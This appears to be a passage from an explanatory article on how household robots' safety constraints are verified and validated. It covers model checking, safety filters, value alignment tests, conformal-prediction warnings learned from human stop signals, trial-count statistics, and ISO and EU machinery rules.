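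The proof also covers only the constraints on the list. Tsai and colleagues point out that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one version of a rule, given the evidence available at the time. A rule about carrying hot drinks, for example, might mention people but leave out the dog. In their argument, they assume that faulty software elsewhere in the robot can't bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely.

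### Checking every path through a routine

Reachability analysis deals with motion. Engineers can check rules about order and conditions with a model checker, like the one used on routines that owners build on a screen.

Suppose a model of the tea delivery has six places where the robot can be, a cup that is absent, cold or hot, a door that is open or closed, and an armchair that is occupied or empty. That makes 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 situations. Starting with the robot in the kitchen, the model checker follows every action the robot could take and every outside event in the model, such as someone sitting down, until it finds no new situations. If the robot carries hot tea past an occupied armchair in none of them, the routine obeys the rule. Otherwise the checker returns a sequence of events that breaks the rule, such as the door closing, the robot taking the long way round, and someone sitting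 down just before it arrives.

Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations, so adding 20 facts would turn 72 situations into about 75 million. Engineers therefore leave most of the home out of the model, and the proof doesn't cover what they leave out. For example, if the model doesn't include someone topping up a cold cup with hot tea, the checker won't find the accident that follows.

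### A learned policy behind a filter

Because a filter works with any planner, its safety proof still holds when a large neural network drives the robot, even if the network sends random commands. But the proof doesn't show that the tea will reach the table. A policy trained without the filter has never been overridden, so it may keep steering toward the vase after every override, leaving the robot safe but unable to finish the task.

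The filter also needs to perceive the room independently of the policy. If they share a vision network, a single mistake by that network can make the policy drive at the vase and the filter approve the command. If the filter uses a neural network's approximation of the safety value, engineers need a separate proof about the approximation or must fall back on testing and statistics.

### Replaying scenes for the user

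The simplest way to validate a constraint is to show the user simulations of the robot's motion in a set of scenes and have them mark each one as acceptable or not. Choosing the scenes well can matter more than having many of them.

Suppose the owner wants the robot to stay 0.5 m from people, but it has stored a limit of 0.4 m. If the owner views scenes of the robot passing people at random distances of up to 3 m, only those between 0.4 and 0.5 m reveal the mistake, which is one scene in 30. Twenty random scenes have about an even chance of including one. A single scene at 0.41 m, just outside the stored limit, would reveal the mistake. A scene at 0.39 m, which the robot would refuse to carry out, tests for the opposite error. If the owner sees nothing wrong with it, the stored limit may be too cautious.

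Those two scenes test the number in the rule, but not whether it is the right kind of rule. Other scenes should vary things the owner may care about, such as whether the cup is empty or which side of the vase the robot passes. People tend to approve faulty rules after picturing them working well, so the software should look for motions that the rule permits and the owner might object to. The software can find some mismatches by itself, as Xie and colleagues' method does when its guess ends up at the edge of the hypothesis space.

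### A driver's test for robots

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues studied how short such a test can be. They wanted one set of questions that works for any robot, like a driving test. They call this verification, but it is validation in the sense used here because it compares the robot's values with a person's.

In their basic version, the person and the robot both score motions by adding up weighted features. Each question offers two motions, and the robot passes if it agrees with the person every time:

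robot's weights × (features of the motion the person prefers − features of the other motion) > 0

Suppose the score subtracts 1 point for each second and a penalty for crossing the rug. The owner would accept a 20-second detour to spare the rug but not a 40-second one, so the test presents the robot with both choices. A robot with a rug penalty of 25 chooses as the owner would in both cases and passes. A robot with a penalty of 15 crosses the rug to save 20 seconds, and a robot with a penalty of 100 takes the 40-second detour, so both fail. Every robot with a penalty between 20 and 40 passes this test, and all others fail.

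If the owner never wants the robot to cross the rug, these questions aren't enough, because a long enough detour can outweigh any penalty. The test would have to include the longest detour the robot could face, or someone would have to check that the robot stores the rug as a constraint rather than a penalty.

Brown and colleagues tried the idea in a driving simulator. The software collected a simulated person's preferences and reduced them to a short test. The best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the software had collected. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. That figure counts good robots that failed together with bad robots that passed, although only the second error is dangerous.

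The method assumes that the robot consistently picks the highest-scoring motion and scores the same features as the person. A tester who can only watch the robot's actions, such as someone who buys a robot with a large learned policy, can't get an exact answer, because a robot that acts correctly once might act differently in the same state next time. Brown and colleagues also proved that two specially built test environments can be enough to check a robot for a whole family of environments. However, the tester must be able to build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, which no owner can do.

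A later dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), describes eight sanity checks for the reward functions that people design to score self-driving cars' behavior.

### Turning stopped runs into a warning

Between a proof and a short quiz lies a statistical guarantee. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, built a warning system from stop signals. Conformal prediction is a method for setting a threshold so that a chosen share of future cases falls within it, whatever the distribution of the data. The system works like this:

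1. A person watches runs of the robot's policy, usually in simulation, and stops any that become unsafe. The software saves the state at each stop.
2. For each saved state, the software measures the distance to the nearest other saved state.
3. It sorts these distances and picks one by its rank.
4. The chosen distance becomes a radius. The robot gives a warning whenever its state comes within that radius of any saved state.

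The rank depends on the number of stopped runs and on the miss rate, the share of unsafe runs that may pass without a warning:

rank = (stopped runs + 1) × (1 − miss rate), rounded up

With 25 stopped runs and a miss rate of 10%, the software calculates 26 × 0.9 = 23.4 and rounds up, so it uses the 24th smallest distance. If the next unsafe run comes from the same source as the first 25, its distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 26th, so the chance that it ranks in the first 24 is 24/26, or about 92%.

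A lower miss rate requires more stopped runs. For a 5% miss rate, the software needs at least 19, because it then uses the 19th-smallest distance (20 × 0.95 = 19), which is the largest one available. With 18 runs, it would still need a 19th distance. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 stopped runs. Only unsafe runs count, so collecting the data is slow when the robot is rarely unsafe. If one run in 100 is unsafe, a person would have to watch about 1,900 runs to collect 19 stops.

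Suppose, for example, that the owner stops the robot four times, at 10, 14, 15 and 30 cm from a vase, and accepts a miss rate of 40%. The distances from each stop to the nearest other stop are 4, 1, 1 and 15 cm. The rank is 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the third smallest distance is 4 cm, so the robot warns within 4 cm of any earlier stop. The warning region therefore covers 6 to 19 cm and 26 to 34 cm from the vase. If the robot starts at 22 cm, it gives no warning there, even though the owner once stopped it farther away, at 30 cm. This happens because the software checks only whether a state resembles earlier stops and doesn't account for the greater risk of being closer to the vase.

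Feldman and colleagues improved on this by also using states from safe runs. Their score is the squared distance to the nearest stopped state minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one. In their tests, this version gave fewer false alarms at the same miss rate.

### What the miss rate promises

The guarantee concerns runs that the person would have stopped. To find how often the robot becomes unsafe without a warning, multiply the two rates:

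unsafe runs without a warning ≤ miss rate × share of runs that are unsafe

If 52% of runs are unsafe and the miss rate is 10%, at most 5.2% of all runs become unsafe without a warning.

This is an average over all the sets of stopped runs an owner might have supplied, but each owner supplies only one. Statisticians know how much the result varies between sets for a related form of conformal prediction. With that form, about 27% of sets of 25 stops would give a true miss rate above 10%, and about 3% would give one above 20%. When Feldman and colleagues tested their own method 1,000 times with 30 stops, the results mostly stayed close to the target.

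The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. A system that warns constantly misses nothing, and the formula would count it as a success. The guarantee also holds only for the same policy under the same conditions. Suppose a fifth of future unsafe runs involve a new hazard, such as a glass table that arrived after the owner's last stop, and the system misses all of them. If it still misses 10% of the rest, the overall miss rate becomes 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%. Feldman and colleagues also give a general limit for any change of this size, which with 25 stops allows a miss rate of about 45%. (The theorem as printed has its inequality the wrong way round, but the proof supports this reading.)

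They tested such a change by varying the side of a room where a simulated drone started, which affected the obstacles it tended to hit. When at least a quarter of the recorded runs had started on each side, the miss rate stayed near the chosen 5% regardless of how often the drone later started on either side. When the recordings included no runs from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as the drone started there more often.

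The same reasoning applies to two people with different standards. The software can build a region from each person's stops and check whether that region covers the other person's stops. If it doesn't, the robot can keep both regions and warn when it enters either, which suits a household whose members disagree about what is too close.

### From warnings to safer flights

In the first experiment, a simulated quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) had to cross a room with four obstacles that its controller didn't know about. It crashed in 52% of runs, and these crashes supplied the stop labels automatically. With 25 of these labels and a miss rate of 20%, the warning system triggered often, and the quadcopter didn't collide with anything in 50 test flights.

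A warning alone doesn't get the drone across the room, so Feldman and colleagues compared four ways of using what the software had learned, with the miss rate set to 10% where it applied:

| Method | Collisions in 50 simulated flights |
|---|---|
| Switch to a recorded safe flight when the plan enters the region | 14% |
| Treat the region as forbidden | 32% |
| Add a penalty for entering the region | 30% |
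| Switch to actions that a neural network predicts are safer | 50% |

Forbidding the region moved the crashes to the corners of the obstacles. The drone flew where the original controller never had, so the recorded crashes no longer represented its mistakes. The best method kept the original controller until the planned path entered the region, then steered towards a safe flight recorded earlier. Its collision rate of 14% is well above the 5.2% from the formula, which is only a rule of thumb here because the drone can crash after a warning. In a larger comparison, with 500 flights at each setting, the collision rate was close to the formula's value.

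The warning system also worked with camera images. One researcher watched 200 simulated flights controlled by a neural network and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. Over 20 random splits of this data, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen level.

For the final test, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for instance because the drone went under a table or through a ladder. The researchers set the miss rate to 9.6%, aiming to limit unsafe behaviour to 5% of flights. A real drone then made 30 flights, five on each of six routes. It flew higher above the table than it would have with the original controller, and went round the ladder instead of through it. Unlike in simulation, its warning score sometimes crossed the threshold, possibly because the real drone didn't move exactly as the model predicted.

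These results show that a few dozen stops can make a robot considerably safer, but a researcher did the labelling, so they don't show that lay users could supply the stops. A motion-capture system also tracked the real drone more closely than would be possible in most homes. The method assumes that what counts as unsafe stays the same over time, so it doesn't cover hazards that move, such as people walking around.

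### How many trials without an accident

Thirty flights are also too few to confirm a 5% failure rate. If a robot fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty trials without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 10%. To show with the same confidence that a robot spills hot tea on someone in no more than 1 trip in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trips without a spill. If it spilled once, they would need about 4,700 trips.

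Even one spill in 1,000 trips is a poor target for a busy household, because at 20 trips a day it allows about seven spills a year. One spill in ten years means one in 73,000 trips, and showing that rate takes about 219,000 trials without a spill. That is too many for a single household to run, though a manufacturer with a large fleet could do it.

The trials must also resemble the robot's later use. Three thousand trips past the same vase in the same room provide little evidence about how the robot will behave in other rooms. If the owner teaches a new rule, the robot is no longer quite the same as the one tested. It therefore makes sense to keep the filter's program fixed and let users change only the list of constraints it enforces. The manufacturer can then verify the program once, by proof or testing, for many possible constraints, and the household only has to check its own list.

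### The standards for service robots

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that help people outside factories. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval as of June 2026. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not medical use, and sets requirements for physical contact between robots and people. Tsai and colleagues note that ISO 13482 deals with hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, under intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Property would include the vase, but the new edition's published scope doesn't mention limits that users teach.

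Standards for humanoids are less advanced. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without safety fences within 18 months and says the standards for this are far from ready. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which is meant to set common requirements for industrial and service robots, was still a working draft in April 2026. Cutting the power is a reasonable way to stop a wheeled robot, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby.

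### Rules that owners add after the sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive.

The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. This exclusion probably covers a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. It is less clear whether a humanoid robot that carries tea counts as a household appliance, and it would be hard to argue that a robot built for care homes is for domestic use.

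Where the regulation applies, it covers rules that users add. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. The control system must prevent both the machine and operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. "Operator" means anyone who operates or adjusts the machine, so it includes an owner who teaches a rule.

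An owner could therefore tell the robot to stay off the rug, but could not shorten the distance from people that the manufacturer's assessment relies on. Adding a limit can be hazardous too. If the rug is off limits and an armchair blocks the other side, a robot carrying hot tea may have nowhere to go when a child runs towards it. A manufacturer could let the fixed safety functions override household rules in such cases, though the robot would then sometimes drive over the rug.

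Several other requirements are relevant to robots that learn from lay users. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions. A robot whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the robot at any time. Its software must record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. The control system must also prevent anything the machine is holding from falling, which would apply to a robot carrying a full cup.

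The European Union also defines a "substantial modification" as a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates enough new risk to require further protective measures. Rewriting the filter's code might count, but entering a rule through the robot's teaching screen normally would not, because the manufacturer planned for owners to do that.

Learned safety functions need a special assessment procedure if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The scope of this phrase is uncertain. In an unofficial interpretation, the testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it covers any machine-learning model, even one that stopped learning before the sale. If so, a neural-network boundary like SECURE's would need the special procedure however little it changed in the home.

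The European Union is also changing its rules for AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission still has to write the new requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that goes on sale in early 2027 will therefore have to meet the general machinery rules before the AI requirements take effect.
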